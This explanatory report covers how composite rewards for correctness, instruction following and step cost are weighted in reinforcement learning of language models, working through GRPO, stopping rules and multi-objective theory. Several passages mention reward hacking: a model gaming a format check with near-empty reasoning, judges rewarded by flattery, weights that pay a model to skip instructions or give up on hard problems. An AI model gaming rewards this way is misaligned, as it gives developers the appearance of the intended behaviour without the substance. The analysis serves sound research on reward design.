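# Composite Rewards for Correctness, Instruction Following and Step Cost, and How Their Weights Shape Model Behaviour

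## What a composite reward is and how it trains a model

A composite reward is a single number, computed from several scores, that developers use to train an AI model. For a large language model, which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the scores are usually one for a correct answer, one for following the instructions or the required layout, and a penalty for the amount of work done. Developers choose how much each score counts, and training adjusts the model to increase the total. If skipping an instruction raises the total more than following it would, training makes skipping more common, whether or not anyone intended that.

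Composite rewards are used in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that usually comes after a model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents. The model produces its own attempts and learns from their scores, rather than imitating good answers supplied by developers as it does in ordinary fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than writing one, such as mathematics and programming. Developers rely on it heavily for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

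### How a score changes a model

In each round of training, the model receives a prompt, such as a maths problem, and produces several complete attempts, called rollouts. The rollouts differ because the model draws each token at random from a set of probabilities, which depend on numbers called parameters. A program scores every rollout, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) traces this way of adjusting parameters to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992.

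The quantity to maximise is the expected reward, from which Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the whole family of methods:

J(θ) = Σ p(τ) · R(τ)

Here τ is a rollout, p(τ) is the probability that a model with parameters θ produces it, and R(τ) is its reward. The sum runs over every text the model could write. There are too many to list, so the algorithm works from a sample. For each sampled rollout, it finds the change in parameters that would make that rollout more likely and multiplies the change by the reward. It then averages the results. This calculation uses only the total reward, not its separate terms.

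Raw rewards make a noisy multiplier, so most algorithms first subtract a baseline. The result is the advantage: how much better a rollout scored than expected. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method in wide use according to Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, takes its baseline from the other rollouts on the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

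Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A cap on how much one update can gain from shifting a token's probability and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model keep the changes small. As Shen and colleagues point out, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so useful and useless passages get equal credit. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Some later variants, such as Dr. GRPO, drop the division by the standard deviation.

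### The basic formula

Most composite rewards elaborate on one weighted sum:

R = w_c·C + w_i·I − λ·n

C is the correctness score, typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. I is the instruction score, on a similar scale, and n is the number of units of work. The weights w_c and w_i set how much C and I add to the reward, and λ, the penalty rate, is the reward lost per unit of work. Combining several scores into one is called scalarisation.

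To compute C, a program must recognise a right answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a reasoning model that has to put its final answer to a maths problem in a fixed place, such as a box, where a rule can compare it with the reference answer. For programming problems, the training software runs the model's code against test cases. Agents, which are models that act over many turns with tools, can earn reward for progress as well as for completing the task. Some checkers give partial credit. *Video-FLAIR* (Kulkarni and Fazli, 2026) scores a numerical answer as 1/(1 + error²), so an error of 1 earns 0.5 and an error of 2 earns 0.2.

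The simplest way to score I is with a parser that checks only the layout of the output, in which case I is called a format term. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) give one point for a correct answer and one for a response with a labelled reasoning section and the answer in its proper place. They also require at least 100 characters of reasoning. Without that rule, a model could earn the format point by writing almost nothing under the label. This would be a small case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what its designers wanted. A parser cannot check whether a response follows an instruction such as "explain this to a beginner". For such instructions, developers use a reward model trained on human preferences or an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output, often against a written list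 of criteria (a rubric). LLM judges can overrate long or flattering answers.

Counting n is easy by comparison, since software can log tokens, reasoning steps, tool calls or turns. The choice of unit still matters, because a penalty per tool call does not apply to long reasoning, while a penalty per token, or length penalty, applies to everything the model writes.

### Exchange rates

The weights mean little one at a time. What counts is the exchange rate between them: how much of one term equals one unit of another. Take an invented reward with w_c = 1, w_i = 0.3 and λ = 0.01. Dividing by λ turns everything into steps, so a correct answer is worth 100 steps and compliance is worth 30. Suppose a model produces these four rollouts on one prompt:

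| Rollout | Steps | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, ignores the instruction | 10 | 0.90 | +1.07 |
| Correct and compliant | 45 | 0.85 | +0.91 |
| Wrong but compliant | 1 | 0.29 | −0.85 |
| Correct and compliant | 110 | 0.20 | −1.14 |

The answer that ignores the instruction gets the higher reward. The compliant answer took 35 more steps, which subtracted 0.35 from its reward, while following the instruction added only 0.30. The compliant answer would have scored higher if it had taken 39 steps instead of 45.

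The bottom of the table is more troubling. The 110-step answer's only fault is its length, yet it scores below a wrong answer that took one step, and training discourages it the most. Under this reward, a well-formatted wrong answer that takes one step scores higher than a correct, compliant one that takes more than 101 steps.

Multiplying w_c, w_i and λ by ten would change nothing under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation removes their common scale. Doubling λ alone halves the number of steps that a correct answer is worth, to 50, and the number that compliance is worth, to 15. Dividing by the standard deviation can also distort the weights' effect. If every rollout in a group has the same C and I, length alone determines the advantages, however small λ is.

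Published weights need to be read alongside the range of each score, because both determine how much a component can change the total reward. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) lists weights of 0.9 for accuracy, 0.1 for format and 1 for length. Although length has the largest weight, if the length scores of two rollouts differed by 0.05, length would change the total by only 0.05, while a wrong answer would lower it by 0.9.

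### Adding, gating and multiplying

The basic formula adds its terms together. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), for example, subtracts α·L/L_max from the original reward, where L is the response length and L_max the maximum length. The paper recommends a small α so that the penalty does not disturb the rest of the reward too much. Adding is simple, and it makes it easy to work out how much of one term offsets a given amount of another. But each term contributes independently of the others, so a wrong answer can make up some of its lost reward by being short, which Li and colleagues call a compensatory effect.

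Gating makes one term conditional on another. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), on a small model from the phone maker vivo, describes a length reward that is zero for wrong responses. The effect of gating depends on which term is gated. In the invented example, removing the step cost for wrong answers would raise the reward for the one-step wrong answer from 0.29 to 0.30. Rewarding compliance only when the answer is correct would instead lower it to −0.01, below the reward for the 110-step correct answer.

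One argument against applying the length penalty only to correct answers is that wrong answers can then run to any length without penalty. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* penalizes the length of wrong answers too, so that a small model does not waste tokens on problems it cannot solve. Li and colleagues object for a different reason: applying the penalty only to answers with a perfect score works when answers are simply right or wrong, but not when a reward model gives graded scores.

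Their alternative is multiplying. They scale the task reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

R = (task reward) × 1 / (1 + α·ℓ/ℓ̄)

where ℓ is the length of the rollout, ℓ̄ is the average length in its group and α sets the strength. A wrong answer with a task reward of zero stays at zero, however short it is. With α = 1 and correctness as the only task reward, the three correct rollouts in the table would score 0.81, 0.48 and 0.27 in order of length, and the wrong one 0. The pressure to be brief also grows with the quality of the answer, since an answer with half the task reward loses half as much for the same extra length.

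The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* also multiplies the answer reward by a format penalty, and *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) replaces the usual weighted sum with a function that ties a learned conciseness score to the outcome reward. The drawback of multiplying is that the step cost is no longer fixed. And if correctness multiplies every other term, a group in which every answer is wrong provides no training signal about following instructions, which could matter on hard problems.

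### From two terms to seven

The reward that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, gave equal weight to accuracy and format and had no penalty for length. The format term required the model to put its reasoning inside designated tags. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, and training ran for 10,400 steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that responses grew steadily longer, which DeepSeek welcomed as a sign that the model was learning to use more thinking time.

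Some growth of that kind is waste. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on accuracy and format alone and counted words associated with checking before and after the correct answer first appeared. Accuracy rose, but so did the amount of checking after the correct answer. The paper attributes this to GRPO, which gives the surplus checking in a successful rollout the same advantage as the reasoning that found the answer.

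DeepSeek added more reward terms for R1 itself. One rewarded a higher share of target-language words in the chain of thought, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. This term slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the result easier to read. DeepSeek also added reward models for helpfulness and safety, but didn't use them for reasoning problems, where it considered them too vulnerable to reward hacking.

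*Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a report published the same month by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, added a length reward to curb overthinking. Within each group, the shortest rollout receives +0.5, the longest receives −0.5, and the others fall linearly in between, except that a wrong answer can receive a negative length reward but not a positive one. Training begins without the length reward, which is later multiplied by a weight and added to the main reward. The penalty per token depends on the range of lengths in the group. For a correct answer, 100 extra tokens lower the length reward by 0.1 before weighting if the group runs from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but by only 0.01 if it runs from 1,000 to 11,000.

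By 2026 some rewards had many more parts. Video-FLAIR trains a model to answer questions about images and video in one of three modes: direct, concise or deep reasoning. For each question the model produces eight rollouts, two in each mode and two in which it chooses the mode itself. Kulkarni and Fazli score them with seven terms:

| Term | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1.00 | Correctness, by a rule that depends on the type of answer |
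| Compliance | 0.60 | Use of the assigned mode, within its word budget |
| Selection | 0.40 | Whether a free choice of mode was the best one for the question |
| Verifier | 0.35 | A second model's view of how well the reasoning fits the images |
| Format | 0.25 | Correct tags |
| Cost | 0.20 | Length and mode, with a higher charge on easier questions |
| Balance | 0.20 | An even spread of modes across the group |

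The answer term has the largest weight, but the compliance score ranges from −2 for a broken format or the wrong mode to +0.5 for a proper response. After weighting, that range is 1.5, which is more than a correct answer adds to the sum before normalisation. Video-FLAIR then normalises each term separately, which changes the balance again.

The model averaged 412 tokens per response with only the answer and format terms, and 67 with the full method, which was also more accurate on all three benchmarks in the comparison. The whole difference can't be attributed to the cost term, because the run with only two terms also lacked the rollouts in assigned modes. To decide which mode the selection term should favour, Kulkarni and Fazli multiply a score for accuracy and visual evidence by one minus the cost of the mode. When they removed the cost factor from that calculation and changed nothing else,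 average length rose from 67 to 394 tokens while accuracy barely moved. Much of the pressure to be brief therefore comes through the selection term, and the weight of 0.20 on cost is a poor guide to how strong that pressure is.

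## What theory says about a fixed cost per step

When a reward consists only of a correctness term and a step cost, simple calculus shows how long a model should work before it stops. Let p(n) be the chance that the answer is right if the model stops after n steps. The expected reward is

w_c·p(n) − λ·n

One more step adds w_c times the increase in p and subtracts λ. If each step helps less than the one before it, a model that maximises expected reward continues only while

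w_c · [p(n+1) − p(n)] > λ

Steps already taken don't affect this rule, because their cost is the same whether the model stops or continues. *OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reward with w_c = 1 and interprets λ as the rise in the chance of a correct answer that would justify one more token. At λ = 0.0001, another 1,000 tokens are worth writing only if they raise that chance by more than ten percentage points.

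The rule describes the best response to the reward, but training may not reach it. When Ehab and colleagues trained a stopping rule from scratch with a low λ, it got stuck almost always continuing. They had to start with a higher λ and lower it in stages.

### Easy tasks, hard tasks and giving up

To compare tasks of different difficulty, suppose that the chance of success follows the curve

p(n) = 1 − e^(−n/τ)

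A larger τ means a harder task: success reaches 63% after τ steps and 86% after 2τ. With w_c = 1 and no instruction term, the best length is the point where the slope of the curve, (1/τ)·e^(−n/τ), has fallen to λ. Solving for n gives

best length = τ · ln(1/(λτ)), with success 1 − λτ

When λτ is 1 or more, even the first step costs at least as much reward as it adds, so the best length is zero. The table applies the formula to an easy task and a hard one. Its last column uses a gated cost, which applies only to correct answers.

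| Task | λ | Cost on every answer | Cost on correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (τ = 10) | 0.01 | 23 steps, 90% success | 22 steps, 89% success |
| Hard (τ = 50) | 0.01 | 35 steps, 50% success | 40 steps, 55% success |
| Easy (τ = 10) | 0.02 | 16 steps, 80% success | 15 steps, 78% success |
| Hard (τ = 50) | 0.02 | 0 steps, 0% success | 22 steps, 36% success |

When the step cost applies to every answer, doubling λ cuts seven steps from the easy task and lowers accuracy by ten percentage points. On the hard task, the number of steps falls from 35 to zero, and the model would do best to give any answer immediately.

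Length is also a poor sign of difficulty under this reward, because a short response can mean that the task was easy or that it was too hard to justify more steps. At λ = 0.01, the best length rises to about 37 steps for tasks with τ near 37, then falls as τ increases. At τ = 80, the best length is only 18 steps, and the success rate is 20%.

*PACE* (2026) derives a similar limit without assuming a curve. If the shortest correct solution takes L* tokens, it earns 1 − αL*, where α is the penalty rate, while an immediate wrong answer earns zero. Solving the problem therefore earns more only if α is below 1/L*. A problem that needs 10,000 tokens requires a rate below 0.0001, and at that rate wasting 500 tokens on an easy problem lowers the reward by less than 0.05. *PACE* concludes that no single rate suits both problems, and makes the penalty proportional to the share of attempts that succeed.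 The 1/L* limit also assumes that the model finds the solution every time. If 10,000 tokens bring success only half the time, the limit on α is half as high.

Giving up on hard tasks can be the right choice. Suppose a developer has 16 steps to divide between one easy task and one hard task from the table. Using all 16 on the easy task yields 0.80 correct answers on average, while using eight on each yields 0.70. If λ reflects what a step is worth, a fixed penalty per step directs effort to where it produces the most correct answers. The penalty becomes a problem when a developer chooses λ to trim padding from easy answers without considering what a solution to a hard problem is worth. *PACE* avoids this problem by penalizing each token more on easy problems than on hard ones, but it produces fewer correct answers for the same total number of tokens.

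### Charging only correct answers

If only correct answers pay the cost, the expected reward with w_c = 1 becomes

p(n) · (1 − λ·n)

Under this reward the first step is always worth taking, because failure carries no penalty and an early success earns nearly the full reward. At λ = 0.02, the model no longer abandons the hard task; it works for about 22 steps and succeeds 36% of the time.

On easy tasks, gating the step cost on success slightly shortens the work. Nearly every attempt succeeds, so the cost still applies to nearly every attempt, and any success that another step might add is worth less than 1 because the cost of the earlier steps is subtracted from it.

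Long wrong answers still receive no penalty for their length. The linear form also introduces a flaw, because a correct answer longer than 1/λ steps (50 steps at λ = 0.02) scores below zero and therefore below a wrong answer.

*GRPO-LEAD* (2025) uses a formula without that flaw. A correct answer receives a reward of exp(−αz), which is always positive, where z measures how unusually long the answer is and α sets the strength of the penalty. A wrong answer receives −1. *GRPO-LEAD* notes that the expected reward is then positive only if the chance of success is above about 50%. That threshold would matter if the model could decline to answer and score zero. If every attempt is either right or wrong, GRPO's baseline cancels any constant added to all the rewards, so lowering the reward for a wrong answer by 1 is equivalent to raising the reward for a right one by 1. Either change makes length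 matter less relative to correctness.

Some developers reward brevity in wrong answers as well as correct ones. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* attributes the poorer results of this design to short wrong answers earning about as much as long correct ones. *Think Twice* (2026) proves that even with gating, which limits the brevity reward to correct answers, long correct answers can get a negative advantage once most attempts at a problem succeed.

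### Shortest paths and discounting

Per-step penalties are much older than language models. In a shortest-path problem, such as a robot finding its way out of a maze, the usual reward is −1 for every step until the robot reaches the goal. The quickest route therefore has the highest total reward. The size of the penalty doesn't change which route is best, so a reward of −10 per step would favour the same one.

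That works only if the robot cannot quit. *Stop! Planner Time* (Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, 2024) gives the formal conditions for a version of the problem where chance affects the outcome of each move. At least one policy (a rule for choosing actions) must be certain to reach the goal, and any policy that might never reach it must have an infinite expected cost. A language model can break the second condition at any moment by writing a wrong answer, which ends the attempt at a low total step cost, so the penalty rate has to be weighed against the reward for success.

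Discounting, another standard way to favour speed, multiplies a reward that arrives after n steps by γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1. For small n, γⁿ is close to 1 − (1 − γ)·n, so discounting at γ = 0.98 resembles a step cost of 0.02 on correct answers. The difference grows as attempts get longer. If a correct answer is initially worth 1, after 50 steps it is worth 0.36 under discounting and 0 under the linear cost. After 100 steps, it is worth 0.13 under discounting and −1 under the linear cost.

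Since a failure earns zero at any length, discounting works like a gated cost and never makes a hard task worthless. On the hard task in the table, γ = 0.98 gives a best length of about 34 steps and 50% success. Discounting the −1 charges leads to the same behaviour, because over n steps they add up to −(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which ranks attempts in the same order as γⁿ.

### The value of further thinking

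Metareasoning is the study of how to decide how much to think. Its central quantity is the value of computation, which is how much a computation is expected to improve the outcome, minus its cost in time or energy. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) takes this quantity from work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald in 1991. The stopping rule above is the special case in which the outcome is a right or wrong answer and every step costs λ.

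In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) study how to choose computations by how much they would improve a decision, an idea they trace to independent proposals by J. E. Matheson and I. J. Good in 1968. They assign a fixed cost c to each computation and prove that the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the benefit of knowing everything, divided by c. For a model whose immediate answer has a 25% chance of being right, a cost of λ per step gives a limit of 0.75/λ steps, or 75 steps at λ = 0.01. The limit applies to the average, and single attempts can run much longer. In one of their examples, the best policy keeps computing for as long as the evidence for and against an option keeps cancelling out.

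The smooth curve behind the table is only an illustration, and real progress may come in jumps. Suppose the chance of solving a problem stays at zero until the 40th step, when it rises to 90%. A model that looked only one step ahead would stop immediately, because the first step adds nothing. But at λ = 0.01, all 40 steps cost 0.40 and raise the expected reward by 0.90, so they are worth taking. At λ = 0.025 they cost 1.00, and the best choice is not to start. A model that has already reached step 30 should still finish, because the last ten steps cost only 0.25.

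When returns come in jumps, the model has to compare stopping now with the best later stopping point. Hay and colleagues show that the one-step rule never continues when the best policy would stop, but that it often stops too early, because changing a decision can take several computations. Budd and colleagues note that the rule is optimal if returns diminish and the cost of a step doesn't fall, but that real planning algorithms rarely improve this smoothly. Jumps also complicate training. If the jump comes at the 40th step and every sampled attempt ends before it, all the attempts fail, and a cost on every answer then favours the shortest.

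Ehab and colleagues use a similar argument against stopping rules based only on how likely the current answer is to be right. Their proof compares two unfinished solutions with the same low chance of being right, one a single token away from certain success and the other a dead end. With λ = 0.1, a current chance of 1% and a dead end nine tokens long, a rule with a fixed threshold must treat the two alike and earns an average reward of at most 0.01. A rule that looks ahead earns 0.455, and the ratio between the two rewards grows without limit as the current chance shrinks.

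They then trained a small stopping component on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, keeping the model's other weights fixed. It cut reasoning by 59% on grade-school problems and by 7% on AIME competition problems, and accuracy fell by less than one point on each. In *Re-FORC*, Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues (2025) look ahead more directly by training an add-on to forecast the reward for any number of further tokens. Reasoning stops when the forecast gain no longer covers a set cost per token. This method used up to 26% less computation than fixed cutoffs, with no loss of accuracy.

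A model may also be unable to tell how hard a task is. Suppose the easy and hard tasks in the table are equally common and look identical, and the step cost applies to every answer, with λ = 0.02. The best single length is then 14 steps, which gives 75% success on the easy task and 24% on the hard one. A model that could tell them apart would get 80% on the easy task and 0% on the hard one, and its average reward would be slightly higher. This reward therefore gives a model more incentive to abandon hard problems as it gets better at recognising them.

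One alternative to a fixed penalty per step is to reward progress. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Finetuning* adds a bonus for each block of reasoning, based on how much the block improves the accuracy of the final answer. A useless block gets no bonus, and a long search doesn't build up a penalty as long as it keeps making progress.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

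In all these examples an extra step is at worst useless. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, give a reason to stop even when steps are free: each one is a new opportunity for error. Their theory covers a task with T operations, such as the additions in a long sum, which a model splits into N steps. M is the model's capability, roughly the number of operations it can handle in one step, and C is the greatest difficulty it was trained for. In each step the model picks the wrong sub-question with probability T/C and gets the sub-answer wrong with probability T/(N·M). The final answer is right only if every step is right:

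A(N) = α · [(1 − T/C) · (1 − T/(N·M))]^N

where α is a constant. Smaller steps make each calculation easier, but taking more of them gives the model more chances to pick the wrong sub-question. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls, with its peak at

N* = (T/M) · Z/(Z + 1), where Z = W₋₁(−(1 − T/C)/e)

W₋₁ is the lower branch of the Lambert W function, which solves w·e^w = x for w.

With α = 1, T/M = 0.5 and T/C = 0.01, accuracy is 50% with one step, 56% with four and 45% with thirty. Doubling the number of operations moves the peak from four steps to six, while doubling the model's capability instead moves it to two. Wu and colleagues prove in general that the best number of steps grows with difficulty and shrinks with capability.

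They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 models on hard competition mathematics, using 60 solutions of varied length per question. Accuracy peaked at 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and at 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter model, though each figure is based on only 30 questions. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) uses a different theory, in which reasoning divides a task into a tree of smaller ones, and also predicts that the best length falls as models grow.

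If accuracy does peak, a step cost always moves the model to a point before the peak, because another step at the peak adds no accuracy to offset any positive λ. In the numerical example, λ = 0.01 moves the best length from four steps to three. A reward for correctness alone should lead to the peak, and Wu and colleagues prove that it does for a model that chooses among a fixed set of lengths. They also trained a small GPT-2 model on sums with 24 additions, starting from an even mix of solution lengths. Training with a reward for correct answers moved it toward five-step solutions, which were right 96% of the time, compared with 68% for 24-step solutions. The proof applies less directly to large reasoning models, which don't choose from a fixed set of lengths. In the Qwen3-4B-Base experiment described earlier, which also had no length penalty, the model came to do more checking after it had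 reached the correct answer.

The theory also assumes that any wrong step makes the final answer wrong, but reasoning models often go back and correct themselves. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured how often further reasoning spoils a correct answer. They took 379 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter model already had the right answer and ran four new continuations from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the right answer, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

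Zhou and colleagues offer another explanation for the common finding that accuracy falls at long token budgets. Attempts at easy problems tend to finish early, so those still running are increasingly attempts at hard ones. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the 1.5-billion-parameter model's unfinished attempts fell by 8.3 points. Improvement in the attempts that kept going added 8.5 points, but the change in which attempts remained subtracted 16.8. Across six models of up to 8 billion parameters, every fall in accuracy came from this change.

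This objection applies less to Wu and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5, because they compared solutions to the same question. Even so, an early error may have made a solution long, rather than the length causing the error. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) also compares lengths within each question. On questions that the model solved some of the time, accuracy peaked near or slightly below the average length of correct answers. Length made little difference on easy questions or on the hardest ones. This fits the case for abandoning the hardest questions, since extra tokens barely improved accuracy on them.

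Zhou and colleagues estimated an upper limit on the gains from better stopping by simulating perfect stopping, which uses the answer key to end every attempt at its best point. This raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one, but saved 39% of the tokens. They define the value of continuing as the chance of being right after continuing, minus the chance of being right now, minus λ times the expected number of further tokens, where λ is the cost per token. Further reasoning rarely spoiled a correct answer in their tests, so once a model has a correct answer, the main reason to stop is the token cost.

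## What theory says about adding several goals into one score

The stopping rules above balance one goal, a correct answer, against one cost. A reward that also covers instruction following must balance the goals against each other too. If a developer adds the goals' scores together with fixed weights, a gain on one goal can make up for a loss on another, but no choice of weights will produce some outcomes.

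### Outcomes that no weights select

One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of achievable outcomes that no other achievable outcome dominates. Suppose a developer can choose among three policies:

| Policy | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 |

All three are on the front because none of them beats another on both goals. If accuracy has a weight of w and brevity has a weight of 1 − w, A scores 0.1 + 0.8w, C scores 0.9 − 0.8w, and B always scores 0.45. At w = 0.5, A and C tie at 0.5. At any other weight, one of them scores more than 0.5, so B never has the highest score.

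On a graph of accuracy against brevity, outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and maximising the sum means moving that line outward until it touches the last achievable outcome. B lies inside the line from A to C, where the front bends inward, so the last outcome touched is always A or C. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a well-known limit of linear weights. If B scored 0.55 on both goals, it would lie outside the line from A to C, but it would still have the highest sum only for w between about 0.44 and 0.56.

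The usual reply is that a policy can mix behaviours. A model that behaves like A half the time and like C the other half averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats B on both goals. If only averages matter and mixing carries no penalty, the front never bends inward and there is no reason to choose B. Even so, no weight makes the even mix the single best choice. At w = 0.5 every mix of A and C scores the same, and at any other weight either A or C alone scores highest.

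Users may also not care about averages. Suppose the scores in the table apply to every answer, with partial credit for accuracy, and a user needs at least 0.4 on both goals. B always meets that need and the mix never does. In other cases, people can prefer the mix. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, compare a self-driving car that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and never starts the others. Both cover half the distance on average, but the researchers prefer the second.

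### Can one number express every goal?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities that make up intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues replied that this cannot hold if the reward is a single number, or scalar. They quoted the original paper's statement that a scalar can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" and objected that such combinations miss parts of the Pareto front. They added that no scalar can represent a strict priority, in which the smallest gain on one goal outweighs any gain on another. They also argued that an agent can adapt quickly to changed priorities if it learns about each goal separately, but not if it sees only the total.

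The objection about the front applies to adding scores, not to every way of combining them into one number. Multiplying accuracy by brevity, for example, gives B 0.20 and the other two policies 0.09 each. An even mix of A and C averages 0.09 and loses to B if the developer multiplies the scores for each answer before averaging, but it gets 0.25 and beats B if the developer averages the scores first. Reinforcement learning for language models normally scores each rollout before averaging, so a product reward favours balanced answers there.

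Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when one number is enough. They define a goal as a set of preferences over complete histories of what happens, including gambles between histories. If the score can depend on the whole history, a single number can express the goal exactly when the preferences meet four conditions from classical utility theory:

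- **Completeness:** any two options are comparable, even if the verdict is a tie.
- **Transitivity:** preferences never run in a circle.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them.
- **Continuity:** if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

They add a fifth condition for rewards that depend only on the latest step. It matters less here because most of the rewards this report covers score a finished rollout.

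Some ordinary goals fail these tests. Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an average can break independence. In an invented example, a developer wants the highest accuracy with an average length of at most 500 tokens. Policy P is right 60% of the time and averages 400 tokens. Policy Q is right 90% of the time but averages 800, which is over the limit, so the developer prefers P. Now replace half of each policy's answers with 100-token answers that are right 20% of the time. P falls to 40% accuracy and 250 tokens, and Q to 55% and 450. Both are now within the limit, so the developer prefers Q.

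Giving one goal strict priority over another violates continuity. If correctness comes first and brevity second, a short right answer is better than a long right one, which is better than a short wrong one. But no gamble between the two short answers is exactly as good as the long right one, because the gamble is worse if it carries any risk of error and better only if it carries none.

Bowling and colleagues also discuss a 2022 proof by Miura that rewards with several components can express strictly more goals than scalar rewards can. They point out that the additional goals must violate at least one of the conditions. The two sides therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about whether such goals are reasonable. A developer with a budget could reasonably want a cap on average tokens, so it is hard to insist that every goal satisfy independence.

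### Right goals, wrong proportions

Even if a weighted sum can express the goal, someone has to find the right weights. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses the term misweighting for a reward that includes the right goals but gives them the wrong relative importance. A step cost of 0.02 would be misweighted if a step were actually worth 0.01. The paper distinguishes misweighting from two other errors. One is measuring a goal by the wrong quantity, as when a format term checks for reasoning tags instead of clear reasoning. The other is measuring the right thing too narrowly, as when a step cost covers tool calls but not tokens.

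Their experiments used four simulators: road traffic, a city's COVID response, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards for these, including four that were misweighted. They trained agents on each flawed reward and judged the results by the reward they treated as true. In the main experiments, they varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

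For five of the nine flawed rewards, larger networks did worse on the true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. Only one of the five, a traffic reward that penalised lane changes too little, was misweighted. Penalising acceleration, health costs or jerky movement too little caused no such drop. The best-known failure came from a reward that measured the wrong quantity, average speed instead of commuting time. Under it, larger networks stopped a car from merging onto the motorway, which kept the other cars moving fast.

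Misweighting sometimes did harm even where model size made no difference. In Riverraid, longer training on the reward that penalised jerky movement too little first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Four misweightings in small simulators can't establish how often wrong weights do damage in language models, but they do show that it is risky to approve weights after a short trial run. Pan and colleagues also found that most of their flawed rewards were positively correlated with the true ones, so a good match on sample outputs is only weak evidence that the weights are right.

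### Priorities, products and limits

Other ways of combining goals replace the fixed exchange rate with a different assumption. Applied to the three policies above, they give different answers:

| Rule | What the developer assumes | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | One exchange rate holds everywhere | A or C |
| Strict priority for accuracy | No amount of brevity is worth any accuracy | A |
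| Product, scored per answer | Equal percentage changes matter equally | B |
| Brevity of at least 0.4 in every answer | The limit is right, and extra brevity is worth nothing | B |
| Brevity of at least 0.4 on average | The same, and only the average matters | A mix of A and C |
| Pareto dominance | Nothing about trade-offs | None |

Under strict priority, brevity only breaks ties between policies with exactly the same chance of being right. Such ties are rare, so in practice brevity would hardly ever count. A capped bonus is a softer form of priority. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), on training models to search for information, scores answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with a reference and adds at most 0.25 for progress in retrieving evidence. A fully right answer therefore always outranks one with no overlap. But among partly right answers, one that scores 0.3 with the full bonus beats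 one that scores 0.5 with no bonus.

A hard constraint asks the developer for a limit instead of a weight. The standard way to enforce one is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that changes during training. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, write the objective as

L = J_R − Σ λ_k · (J_k − d_k)

where J_R is the expected reward, J_k is the average cost for constraint k, d_k is the limit and λ_k is the multiplier. While the average cost is over the limit, λ_k rises. Once the cost is under the limit, λ_k falls, though never below zero. Girgis and colleagues set each cost to 1 when a rollout breaks a rule and 0 when it doesn't, so a limit of 0.01 means that at most 1% of rollouts may break the rule. That is easier to choose than a weight, because it describes behaviour directly.

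At any moment, though, the model is still maximising a weighted sum. If the goal is the highest accuracy with an average brevity of at least 0.4, the objective is accuracy + λ·(brevity − 0.4). A scores highest when λ is below 1, and C scores highest when it is above 1. At exactly 1, A and C both score 0.6 and B scores 0.5. The best solution uses A for 62.5% of answers and C for the rest, which gives an accuracy of 0.6 and a brevity of exactly 0.4. A multiplier can hold average brevity at the limit this way, but it can't make each answer balanced.

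In GRPO, if the terms are added before they are normalised, the multiplier for one constraint also affects the standard deviation that divides all the others, and so changes their influence. Girgis and colleagues avoid this by normalising each term separately before applying the multipliers.

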